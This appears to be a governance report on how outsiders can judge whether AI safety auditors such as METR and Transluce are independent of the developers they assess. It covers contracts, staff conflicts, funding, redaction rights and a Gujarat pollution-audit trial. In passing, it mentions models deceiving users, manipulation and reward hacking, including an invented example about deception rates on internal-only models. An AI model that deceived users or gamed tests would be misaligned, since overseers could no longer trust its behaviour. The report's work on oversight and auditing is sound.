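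An outsider who wants to know whether an auditor's sources are safe should look at the developer's rules for employees as well as the auditor's contract. Useful questions include whether staff can reach the auditor without their manager knowing, whether the auditor may withhold a source's name from the developer, and who investigates if the developer later disciplines someone who spoke to the auditor. The auditor can answer the first two questions, and a good report would include those answers.

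### What a track record shows

Since contracts are mostly secret, an outsider may want to judge an auditor by what it has published. An auditor that has criticised a developer in public was evidently free to publish that criticism. For example, METR's March review questioned staff survey results that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic could have vetoed this but did not. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

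METR grades its disagreements as minor, significant or critical. A critical disagreement would probably change a report's main conclusion. METR raised none in either sabotage review, so its record does not show how Anthropic would treat one.

More recently, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly in early December 2026, during its pilot, that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Whoever is correct about the scope, Apollo used its right to describe the limits of its work while OpenAI still controlled its access, which is better evidence of that right than the announcement was. The complaint does not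 show that Apollo could publish an equally blunt finding about a model, because different terms govern its findings.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the largest survey of published findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

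Evaluators do publish bad news. But the 211 findings do not show how free auditors under contract are to report, because academics and others can test a public product without signing anything that restricts what they publish. The survey also cannot show how common suppression is, because findings that a developer suppressed could not be in its sample.

The researchers then looked for the companies' responses. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, or 86%, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. To meet that standard, a company had to describe a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The 86% therefore includes any fault that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, which makes it a poor estimate of how often developers ignore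 evaluators. It does suggest that an outsider can use a company's own statements to confirm that it acted on a finding about one time in seven.

Governments also did little in response. The researchers documented some use of the findings in policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. So an auditor who is completely free to publish may still have little effect. A customer or board member can ask the developer what it changed because of each serious finding in a report.

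Silence is much harder to interpret than criticism. An auditor that has published nothing unfavourable may have found nothing, looked in the wrong place, agreed to leave something out, or lost an argument with the developer's lawyers. A simple calculation shows why counting clean reports does not settle the matter. Suppose that a free auditor finds and publishes a serious problem in one audit out of five, while a silenced auditor never publishes one. A reader who starts out thinking that an auditor is equally likely to be free or silenced should, after one clean report, put the chance that it is free at

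0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%.

One clean report hardly changes the chance that the auditor is free to report. At the rate of serious problems assumed so far, ten clean reports lower it to about 10%, which would be strong evidence of silencing if that rate were right. If only one audit in fifty turns up serious problems, the chance after ten clean reports is still about 45%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it probably differs between developers, so the same ten reports could be strong evidence of silencing or almost none.

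Comparing evaluators' findings works better than counting. When several evaluators have tested the same model, an outsider can check whether a contracted auditor was consistently less critical than those who used only the public product. The comparison is rough, since an auditor with deeper access may have good reasons to be less worried. But if outsiders keep finding serious faults in a released model that the contracted auditor had examined, the auditor should be able to explain why it did not mention them.

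### How far an outsider can check reporting freedom

Outsiders can check whether an auditor's contract leaves it free to report if the auditor publishes the clauses on confidentiality, review, redaction, delay and staff interviews. These clauses contain no prices or technical secrets, and OpenAI has already published examples, so it would be hard for a developer to argue that they are too sensitive to release. Once the clauses are published, readers could treat an auditor's claim that it may publish unfavourable findings as "documented". At present most such claims are "declared", or "matched" where the developer has described the same terms.

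The contract clauses would not show how the auditor and developer used them. A developer's lawyer might persuade an auditor by phone to drop a sentence, and only someone with the power to demand the drafts and question both people could find out. Auditors can voluntarily make such changes easier to detect by dating each draft, stating the number of redactions and the reason for each, and publishing the version they wrote before the developer replied. METR has done most of this for Anthropic's risk reports.

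Auditors might be able to signal restrictions they are not allowed to mention by borrowing a practice from internet companies. Some of these companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government demand for data, and drop the statement if one arrives. An auditor could state every quarter that no developer had blocked a report or insisted on a redaction that the auditor thought unjustified. If the statement disappeared, readers would know that something had happened, but not what. The auditor would need to start publishing the statement before any such restriction arose. A developer could forbid the practice in its next contract, so it would be worth asking about any such clause.

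## Checking staff for job, equity and personal ties

An auditing organisation can refuse a developer's money and still assign staff who own shares in the developer, used to work there or hope to. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but its specific minimum terms on ownership, business deals and payment apply to organisations, so an outsider has to check individual staff separately.

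The check should cover everyone who can change the conclusion. That means the testers, their supervisor, whoever approves the report and any board member who can intervene.

| What to ask each person | Where an outsider might find the answer | What usually rests on the person's word |
|---|---|---|
| Do you work for the developer or a competitor now? | Staff pages and professional profiles | Part-time work that nobody advertises |
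| Did you work for either before, and on which models? | Biographies, author lists, credits in system cards | What the person did there |
| Have you consulted for either? | Personal websites, credits in system cards | Most small contracts |
| Have you discussed a job with either? | Nothing, until the person changes jobs | Everything |
| Do you, your partner or your dependants hold shares or options in either? | Almost nothing while the company is private | Everything |
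| Did you sign an agreement on leaving that limits what you can say? | Press reports on the company's standard terms | Whether this person signed one |
| Do you live with, or have a close relationship with, anyone who works there? | Occasionally a news story or public post | Nearly everything |
| Do you share an office with its staff? | Announcements by the auditor or the office | How much contact there is |

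The jobs staff held before joining an auditor are easier to trace than the jobs they take after leaving. For example, METR's staff page *Michael Chen* lists the payments company Stripe as a previous employer and states that Chen has left METR, but does not give his next job. Nothing suggests a conflict in his case, but a reader who wanted to know how many METR staff go on to work for developers would have to trace each person individually. An auditor could publish that number every year without naming anyone.

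### Job talks during an assessment

The clearest documented case comes from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the AEF-1 checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate because the evaluator was not an Anthropic employee.

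Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself. METR has promised to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. If it did so here, AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts covered a conflict that the specific question missed, and the case is a weaker example of a loophole than Bak-Coleman suggests. His one-sentence account omits when the talks began, what the evaluator worked on and whether METR reassigned that person. Anyone using the case against METR should first check METR's disclosure for those details.

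One person's judgement could have mattered a good deal. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) writes that a small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Someone also had to choose between readings of the redacted evidence, much of which METR wrote had "multiple plausible interpretations".

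It is hard to guess which choice a job candidate would have preferred, because a high figure makes Anthropic's researchers look productive but also supports the view that AI development is moving dangerously fast. Readers therefore cannot tell from how alarming the result is whether the talks influenced it.

The American accounting profession's code of conduct requires an audit team member who discusses a job with the client to tell the firm promptly and stop working on that audit until the talks end. The firm must then consider whether someone should recheck the work that person has already done. If METR kept the evaluator on the team during the talks, it was more lenient than the code allows accounting firms to be, even if it disclosed everything.

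### People who came from OpenAI

METR lists Tom Cunningham among its technical staff. Bak-Coleman cites a September 2025 post on Cunningham's website as evidence that he moved from OpenAI. METR credited Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its report on rogue deployments, which covered February and March 2026 and assessed OpenAI and three other companies. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI.

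Cunningham's employment history is therefore public, but someone who read only the checklist would miss it. The credit does not show whether he worked on the part about OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that Cunningham still held OpenAI shares. The report could have clarified both points in a sentence.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. She has said publicly that she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. That removed her financial interest in the company, although her statement is the public's only evidence of the sale. She has also said that she signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, when she left. She thought a strict reading of the clause was probably unenforceable, and in 2024 OpenAI said it was releasing former employees from such promises unless they were mutual. Her case is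 a good reason to ask every former employee of a developer on an audit team what they signed, because a promise not to criticise the developer could conflict directly with the job of reporting on it.

A third case concerns Transluce. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, handle mental health. Hewitt did not hide the consulting work, which Bak-Coleman found on Hewitt's own website. The problem is limited because the consulting and the report covered different subjects, but Hewitt still helped evaluate a model whose safety documentation he had contributed to. This self-review threat does not fade after a fixed number of months.

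### How far back a rule should look

AEF-1's specific question covers only current jobs. Rules in other fields also cover past or planned ties. Bak-Coleman quotes the policy of the scientific journal PNAS, which treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The University of Waterloo's *Conflict of interest guidelines for applications undergoing merit or ethical review* give examples of conflicts for members of its review boards, including plans to work with an applicant in the next six months.

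| Rule | Past ties | Future ties |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's employment question | None | None |
| PNAS | 48 months before submission | None in the 48-month rule |
| University of Waterloo | Six months for joint work or funding, five years for having supervised or trained under the applicant | Joint work planned for the next six months |
| US rules for auditors of listed companies | Any job at the client during the period under audit | About one year before a member of the audit team may take a senior role overseeing the client's accounts |

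The look-back periods differ partly because the consequences of having a tie differ. PNAS only asks authors to declare a tie, which takes little effort, so it can look back four years. The American accounting rule keeps people off an audit, so a long period would rule out many potential auditors. The rule also depends on which accounts the person would audit. An accountant who left a client in September could help audit the following year's accounts, but never the accounts for a period when they worked there.

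If METR applied the PNAS period, Cunningham would have to declare his time at OpenAI. The accounting rule would probably let him work on an assessment of what OpenAI did the following February, unless the assessment covered models or safeguards he had helped to build. Hewitt's case would be more doubtful under the accounting rule because the model was the same.

AI auditors could use both methods. A question about the past four years would produce a fuller disclosure, and a rule with no time limit would bar people from assessing a model or safeguard they had worked on. That rule is close to IEEE's requirement that a verifier had no part in development. AEF-1 could adopt the question and the rule by adding two lines to its checklist.

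Besides waiting periods, Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, and several co-authors work for auditors, so some of the people asking for these rules would be subject to them.

### Shares held by staff and their families

Anthropic names organisations, such as METR and Accenture, as its evaluators, so it is unclear whether its ban on equity covers individual team members or their spouses. American rules for financial auditors explicitly bar everyone on the audit team, as well as their spouses and dependants, from directly owning any of the client's shares.

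Most shares in a private developer belong to investors and to current and former employees, so an auditor's staff are unlikely to own any unless they or their partners have worked there. Once the developer is listed on a stock exchange, anyone can buy its shares, and many people will hold a few through a pension fund. A workable rule would forbid direct holdings but allow diversified funds. It should also cover shares in competitors, since someone who left OpenAI with shares could profit if a harsh report damaged Anthropic.

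Outsiders can check almost none of the job, equity and personal ties between an auditor's staff and the developers it assesses. But they can ask whether staff only ticked a box or had to give the auditor a brokerage statement, which is better evidence even if the auditor keeps it private.

### Friends, partners and shared offices

As Gyges pointed out, METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same research centre. Organisations rarely invent admissions like this, so readers can give it more weight than a claim that flatters METR. But the disclosure leaves out how many people have these ties, which companies are involved and what part those people played in an assessment, so it is too general to help anyone judge a particular report.

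Privacy is a fair reason not to name someone's girlfriend or flatmate. METR could still write, for example, that two of a team's six members had a close relationship with an employee of the developer, and that neither of them drafted the conclusions.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Conflicts of Interest* (2020) gives a more precise test than "social ties". The appearance of a conflict may arise when someone knows that a decision is likely to affect the finances of a household member or someone else with whom they have a "covered relationship", and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. Developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an evaluator who lives with one of those employees could easily meet the first condition, but sharing a canteen with them would not be enough.

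The test is less suited to embedded evaluators, whose closest ties to the developer may form during the engagement. Six METR employees now use workspace at Anthropic, and a declaration signed on their first day would not cover friendships they made later. The auditor should repeat its questions during the engagement and again before it publishes. Under METR's conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, people are to record the full details of each potential conflict and how the person contributed. If staff follow the policy, METR has a written record that it could show to a regulator.

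### Are there enough people without ties?

A rule that excluded everyone with a past job or a friend in the industry could leave an auditor with independent staff who are easy to mislead. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them learned to do it while working at a developer. Someone who has worked at OpenAI may know which records exist and which official answers are incomplete. An evaluator with friends at a developer may hear about a problem that nobody mentions in a formal interview.

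Bak-Coleman expected people to defend former employees by saying they had sold their shares or changed their views. He replied that he objected to the structure, and that public perception matters as well as actual influence. He dismisses steps taken by individuals too quickly. A former employee who has sold every share has less to gain from a mild report than one who has kept theirs, and an informed observer would take that into account.

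The shortage also justifies using people with conflicts more in some jobs than in others. Running a difficult test may require one of a few dozen specialists, but many more people could judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, including statisticians and security engineers with no connection to AI companies. Conflicts are also often specific to one developer. If a third of METR's 35 or so employees had a close tie to Anthropic, more than 20 would remain to fill a team of six, although not all of them would have the right skills. An auditor that cites the shortage to justify using someone with a conflict should be able to say whom else it considered.

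### Recusal, review, disclosure or a ban

Recusal, in which the person leaves the engagement, is the cleanest response when a staff member is discussing a job with the developer or owns its shares. It causes little disruption if the auditor learns of the tie early, but by a later stage the person's choices may already have shaped the analysis.

An auditor can keep someone who has rare knowledge but also ties to the developer if a second reviewer checks that person's work. The reviewer needs to have no tie to the developer, see the raw evidence and be able to change the conclusion. The developer may have to agree to this, since it controls who sees confidential records. A former OpenAI employee could then explain how a monitoring system works while somebody else decides whether it is adequate. The cardiologists' rule for guideline panels follows the same idea.

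Disclosure alone is enough for old or distant ties, and it lets readers make up their own minds. It is a poor remedy for serious ties, because a reader who learns that an evaluator was seeking a job at Anthropic cannot tell how much to discount a figure that could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

None of these measures deals with an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer but hasn't discussed a job with anyone. A ban on joining the developer for a year or two after the audit would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make audit work less attractive to people who could earn far more at a developer, so it makes most sense for those who lead an assessment or approve its conclusions.

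OpenAI's screening of Transluce's embedded staff can catch an assessor with ties to a competitor, but OpenAI has little reason to reject one who would like to work there. Readers of the programme's conflict terms should check whether they bar OpenAI from hiring the assessors for a set period and require any job approach to be reported to Transluce.

A ban on auditors' staff taking jobs with developers they have assessed would be hard to write into a contract. California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a new job, and a promise between two employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law. American accounting rules avoid the first problem by letting the accountant take the job but barring the firm from auditing that client for a time. A similar rule for AI would give audit firms a reason to ask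 staff early about job talks. Outsiders could catch many breaches by checking professional profiles, though usually months after people had begun to rely on the report.

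## A complete check of one engagement

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI suits a complete check because Transluce published the pilot's main terms on 13 November 2026, before the work began. Transluce's staff were due to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices from early December, reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Transluce wants to know how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Transluce's evaluators had worked inside OpenAI, so the pilot has probably started.

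### Who may do the work

OpenAI selected Transluce and must also approve each member of the embedded team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, but Transluce does not say these are the only grounds for rejecting someone. The announcement gives no names or team size, so outsiders cannot yet look up the members' previous jobs.

Until the names appear, the best evidence about staff ties is Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November. It requires staff, board members and closely supervised contractors to report potential conflicts when they carry out or oversee an evaluation. No one who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it may evaluate its systems, and shares owned by a spouse or dependant count towards that interest.

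The ban does not cover past jobs, and the policy does not define "significant". Someone with a large holding in Anthropic could also work on the OpenAI pilot, because the ban covers only the developer under evaluation. Transluce could still deal with such a case under its general duty to mitigate conflicts. It is also unclear whether these rules apply to the pilot, because they cover evaluations of "a particular AI system" and the pilot mainly evaluates OpenAI's tests. Transluce could settle this by confirming that they do.

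### What Transluce can see

Transluce's staff have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They can also review selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines a safety case as a structured argument that it adequately manages the risks of an activity, and expects each case to state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

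Transluce could find deception in these records that OpenAI's tests missed. It may also run some of its own tools and tests on the models, so it doesn't have to rely only on OpenAI's.

The main weakness is that Transluce sees only selected tests and has not explained who selected them or how. If OpenAI had 40 tests and offered its best ten, Transluce could describe all ten accurately and still leave readers with too good an impression of the other 30. On 3 December OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which has sections on monitoring, adversarial auditing and its current suite of tests. Readers will soon be able to look for this kind of selection by comparing that suite with the tests Transluce reviewed, once Transluce names them.

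OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and a request that takes two weeks uses up a third of the six-week schedule, which also runs across Christmas and New Year. The published terms do not mention conversations with OpenAI's employees, so Transluce may have to request those as well.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that assessors cover model alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and those agents' permissions and security controls. Transluce's pilot covers only part of the alignment work and lasts six weeks. Transluce calls it a first step and intends to carry out a more complete assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027.

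### Who pays for it

OpenAI pays no fee to Transluce or its staff. It covers computing costs and supplies devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. OpenAI therefore cannot cut off the team's salaries, but it could halt the work by withdrawing computing support. An outsider should also ask whether the team drafts its report on OpenAI's devices, because OpenAI might then be able to read the drafts.

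Transluce has disclosed more about its donors than the pilot's terms required. In 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as gifts not tied to a particular use. It received nothing directly from any developer. Transluce's rule is looser than that of METR, which refuses gifts from developers' current employees, but Transluce publishes the percentages.

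The 6% is the part of Transluce's revenue that could make it lenient in an assessment of OpenAI. That share is small, and Transluce would have kept the other 94% without it.

The 32% came from people who work for Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Some of them probably own Anthropic shares and would gain if customers left OpenAI for Anthropic. Transluce could not easily replace a third of its revenue, so it might be tempted to be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that an auditor will be too lenient. There is no public evidence that any donor has tried to influence the pilot, and people at Anthropic may support Transluce because they want closer scrutiny of every developer, including their own employer. But if Transluce criticises OpenAI, OpenAI can point to these gifts, and a fair reader would have to take the objection seriously.

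The two figures can't be added to show that OpenAI has influence over 38% of Transluce's revenue. The 32% also doesn't cancel out the 6%, just as Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI don't cancel out. If Transluce assessed Anthropic instead, 32% of its revenue would have come from employees of the audited company, and it would have a much stronger reason to bring in an outside reviewer.

The donors also matter less when readers can check the evidence for a finding. If Transluce publishes a transcript in which a model lies but still passes OpenAI's test, readers can judge the transcript themselves. But if Transluce only calls OpenAI's tests "inadequate", without giving evidence, readers have to rely on its judgement, and the gifts become relevant.

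Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier. It would also exclude free computing and money from foundations that own a developer's shares. Transluce does not give the number of donors, which matters because it is more likely to lose one donor who gave the whole 32% than 50 who each gave a little. The figures also describe 2025, while the pilot runs into 2027. Transluce's 2025 tax return can show its total revenue, but not where its donors work.

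OpenAI probably has more influence over Transluce through the planned 2027 assessment than through its employees' gifts. The two organisations have not settled the assessment's details, so they may be negotiating access while Transluce writes its report. OpenAI could be reading Transluce's criticisms while deciding how much access to give Transluce next.

### What Transluce may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Read literally, that last phrase could cover most of the report, because almost everything Transluce learns about an internal test is non-public until Transluce publishes it. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has announced no such protection,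 although its contract may contain one.

Transluce has the right to tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers would then know about a damaging redaction, but they still could not see the evidence that was removed. Transluce also has not stated how long OpenAI may take to review the report and fix any problems found.

The second restriction, which is more serious, bars Transluce from publishing results related to internal-only models, so its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. An invented example shows how this could mislead readers. OpenAI's test finds that a released model deceives users in 2% of conversations, and Transluce's test finds 3%. For an internal-only model, OpenAI's test again finds 2%, but Transluce's finds 20%. The public report could include only the first comparison, and although everything in it would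 be true, readers would reasonably conclude that OpenAI's test works well.

The terms do not make clear whether Transluce may warn readers that the internal-only results support the opposite conclusion, or whether it may publish those results once OpenAI releases the model. If Transluce had the right to publish one sentence stating whether the internal-only results would change the conclusions, it could protect readers without revealing how the model works.

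### Who sees the full findings

The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the best safeguard in the agreement, because OpenAI's managers cannot use the redaction right to keep a finding from the people who oversee them. The committee would presumably also learn about the internal-only models.

Transluce describes the committee as independent, but its own independence policy classes the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer because substantially the same people govern the Foundation and the company. By that definition, the full findings stay within the developer. Transluce has not said whether the committee receives them as early as OpenAI's managers do, or whether the committee must respond.

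Disagreements over access, redactions or other conditions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and if that fails, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. GovAI recommends a clear escalation route. The steps here are specified, but there are no published deadlines, which could matter a great deal in a six-week engagement. The terms also mention no right to take a serious finding to a regulator, so the route ends within OpenAI's governance.

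### The completed table

| Question | Answer | Source | Grade of evidence | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessors? | OpenAI | Transluce, pilot terms | Declared | OpenAI gives the same grounds for refusal and states how many people it refused |
| Do staff have ties to OpenAI? | Policy bars current employees and people with significant financial interests | Transluce, independence policy | Declared | Named staff, with a dated disclosure for each |
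| What can Transluce see? | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce, pilot terms; NPR | Matched on access to some internal models, otherwise declared | A published list of what OpenAI supplied |
| Who decides on further access? | OpenAI | Transluce, pilot terms | Declared | The contract clause, then the log of requests |
| Does OpenAI pay Transluce? | No fee, but free computing, devices and workspace | Transluce, pilot terms | Declared | OpenAI confirms it, and audited accounts show the value of the computing |
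| Do developers' employees fund Transluce? | 6% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI staff and 32% from Anthropic staff | Transluce, independence policy | Declared | Accounts and a list of large gifts by donor's employer |
| Can OpenAI remove material? | It can request redactions of non-public information | Transluce, pilot terms; NPR | Matched that OpenAI has a role in redaction, otherwise declared | The clause that states who has the final say |
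| What may Transluce not publish? | Results related to internal-only models | Transluce, pilot terms | Declared | The clause, with its definition of "internal-only" |
| Who receives the full findings? | The Foundation board's safety committee | Transluce, pilot terms | Declared | The committee confirms what it received and when |
| Where can disputes go? | OpenAI's contact, then executives and the committee | Transluce, pilot terms | Declared | The clause, with deadlines |

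Transluce's policy is public, but the revenue figures do not count as "documented" because Transluce supplied them itself. Its unfavourable answers, like METR's admission of social ties, deserve more trust than their grade indicates.

### Where OpenAI's statements match

OpenAI and Transluce broadly agree on access. NPR reports that OpenAI's assessors will see some internal models. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that assessors may receive source code, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. None of these is on Transluce's list. OpenAI was describing all four assessors together, so the two statements do not contradict each other, but someone who read only OpenAI's could easily overestimate what Transluce gets.

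The two accounts agree less closely on redaction. Transluce writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, while NPR reports that OpenAI said assessors can publish after the company redacts confidential information. Transluce might be able to refuse a request, but OpenAI has the final say if it makes the redactions itself. NPR was paraphrasing, so the difference may be accidental, but a journalist could settle it by asking both organisations who decides when they disagree.

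OpenAI also says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Transluce may examine such a model but may not publish the results, so the public may learn least about the subject OpenAI emphasises.

The table counts a term as matched only where NPR reports OpenAI's side of it, so its grades are minimums. OpenAI's own announcement has sections on dispute resolution, publication periods, and conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". If one of Transluce's terms appears there in the same form, a reader can raise that row to "matched". A reader could also check whether OpenAI's cooling-off rule limits job moves in both directions, since Transluce's announcement does not mention one.

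### A verdict on each kind of independence

Transluce's technical independence is moderate. It uses its own staff and can run some of its own tests, and nothing suggests that it helped build the tests it is reviewing. But it depends on OpenAI for the models, the transcripts and the selection of tests.

Managerial independence is weak because OpenAI approves the team's members and decides every request for more access. However, the team works for Transluce, not OpenAI, and can escalate a dispute beyond OpenAI's managers.

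On the evidence available, Transluce is fairly independent of OpenAI financially, since it takes no fee and received only a small share of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI's employees. Its reliance on OpenAI for computing weakens that independence. The gifts from Anthropic's employees give OpenAI no control over Transluce's budget, so they belong in a separate warning about how the audit appears. That warning matters more if Transluce's criticisms rest on evidence it cannot publish.

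Transluce has limited freedom to report publicly on released models and none to report publicly on internal-only ones. It can write its own conclusions and describe the conditions it worked under. It can also report everything to the committee, but it has no announced right to report to an authority outside OpenAI.

A score out of ten would hide these differences. An auditor could have ideal staff, funding and access but need the developer's permission to publish anything. It might pass nine of the ten rows and still be unable to warn anyone. A total would count the same committee twice, once for receiving the findings and once for hearing disputes, even though both safeguards would fail if the committee did nothing. It would also combine how favourable an answer is with how well the evidence supports it.

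How much the ban on internal-only results matters also depends on the reader. A customer who uses only OpenAI's released models loses relatively little. A regulator worried about what models do inside the company loses most of what it wanted to know. The committee's members lose nothing, because they receive the full findings.

### What to look for in the final report

The announcement can establish only what the parties planned. Transluce has promised that its final report will document the working conditions using AEF-1. A reader should check that it also contains the following:

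- Every request for more access, with OpenAI's answer and the time it took to answer. If there were no requests, Transluce should explain what else it would have examined.
- The names of the tests it reviewed, the rule for selecting them, and any in OpenAI's December document that it did not see.
- The number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether Transluce objected to any.
- A statement about whether the unpublished results on internal-only models would change the conclusions. If the agreement forbids such a statement, the report should mention that.
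- The staff who did the work and their ties to OpenAI or its competitors, including any Anthropic shares.
- The gifts from both companies' employees, with figures for 2026 if they are ready. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose alongside its results whether it received such funding.
- The dates on which testing ended, OpenAI received the draft, and the committee received the full findings.
- The state of the talks about the 2027 assessment when Transluce finished writing.

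Some of these items could change a verdict. Transluce's technical independence would look much better if OpenAI granted difficult requests quickly and Transluce chose the tests from a complete list. Its freedom to report would look worse, even for released models, if OpenAI insisted on removing a finding that Transluce considered safe to publish.

Transluce has given no publication date for its report. Six weeks from early December runs to mid-January 2027, and writing, redaction and any time for fixes come after that. If the report hasn't been published by the time the second assessment begins, an outsider should ask Transluce whether it has finished writing and OpenAI whether it is still reviewing the report.

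## What a body with legal powers could check

No answer about Transluce's pilot reached the top evidence grade, "inspected", because no body with legal powers has examined the arrangement. The best evidence of what such powers can achieve comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers usually choose theirs. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

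Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants in two industrial regions for two years. For 240 plants nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
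- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. This let the researchers compare false reporting in the two groups.

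| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurement | about 56% | about 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The pattern was clearest for particles in smoke. Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of these readings as above the limit, while the engineers reported 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

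In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The same firms were more truthful when the plant could no longer hire, pay or dismiss them and somebody might repeat their measurements, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the improvement.

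The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest audits changed behaviour where a severe penalty was likely to follow. AI auditors lack comparable enforcement, since the Belfer Center's researchers found binding government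 action in only one of 211 cases.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### What AI regulators could copy

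Random assignment would work with far fewer auditors than Gujarat had. A regulator could exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and draw from the rest, with a separate draw for each specialism, such as biosecurity or alignment. Even a draw among three names would stop a developer from dropping an auditor for being harsh. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an auditor of a frontier developer would. NASA goes further and normally gives its projects no choice of verifier.

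Central payment is also easy to copy, provided the fee covers computing time as well as salaries. If the fee is too low, the auditor will have to do a less thorough audit or accept free help from the developer.

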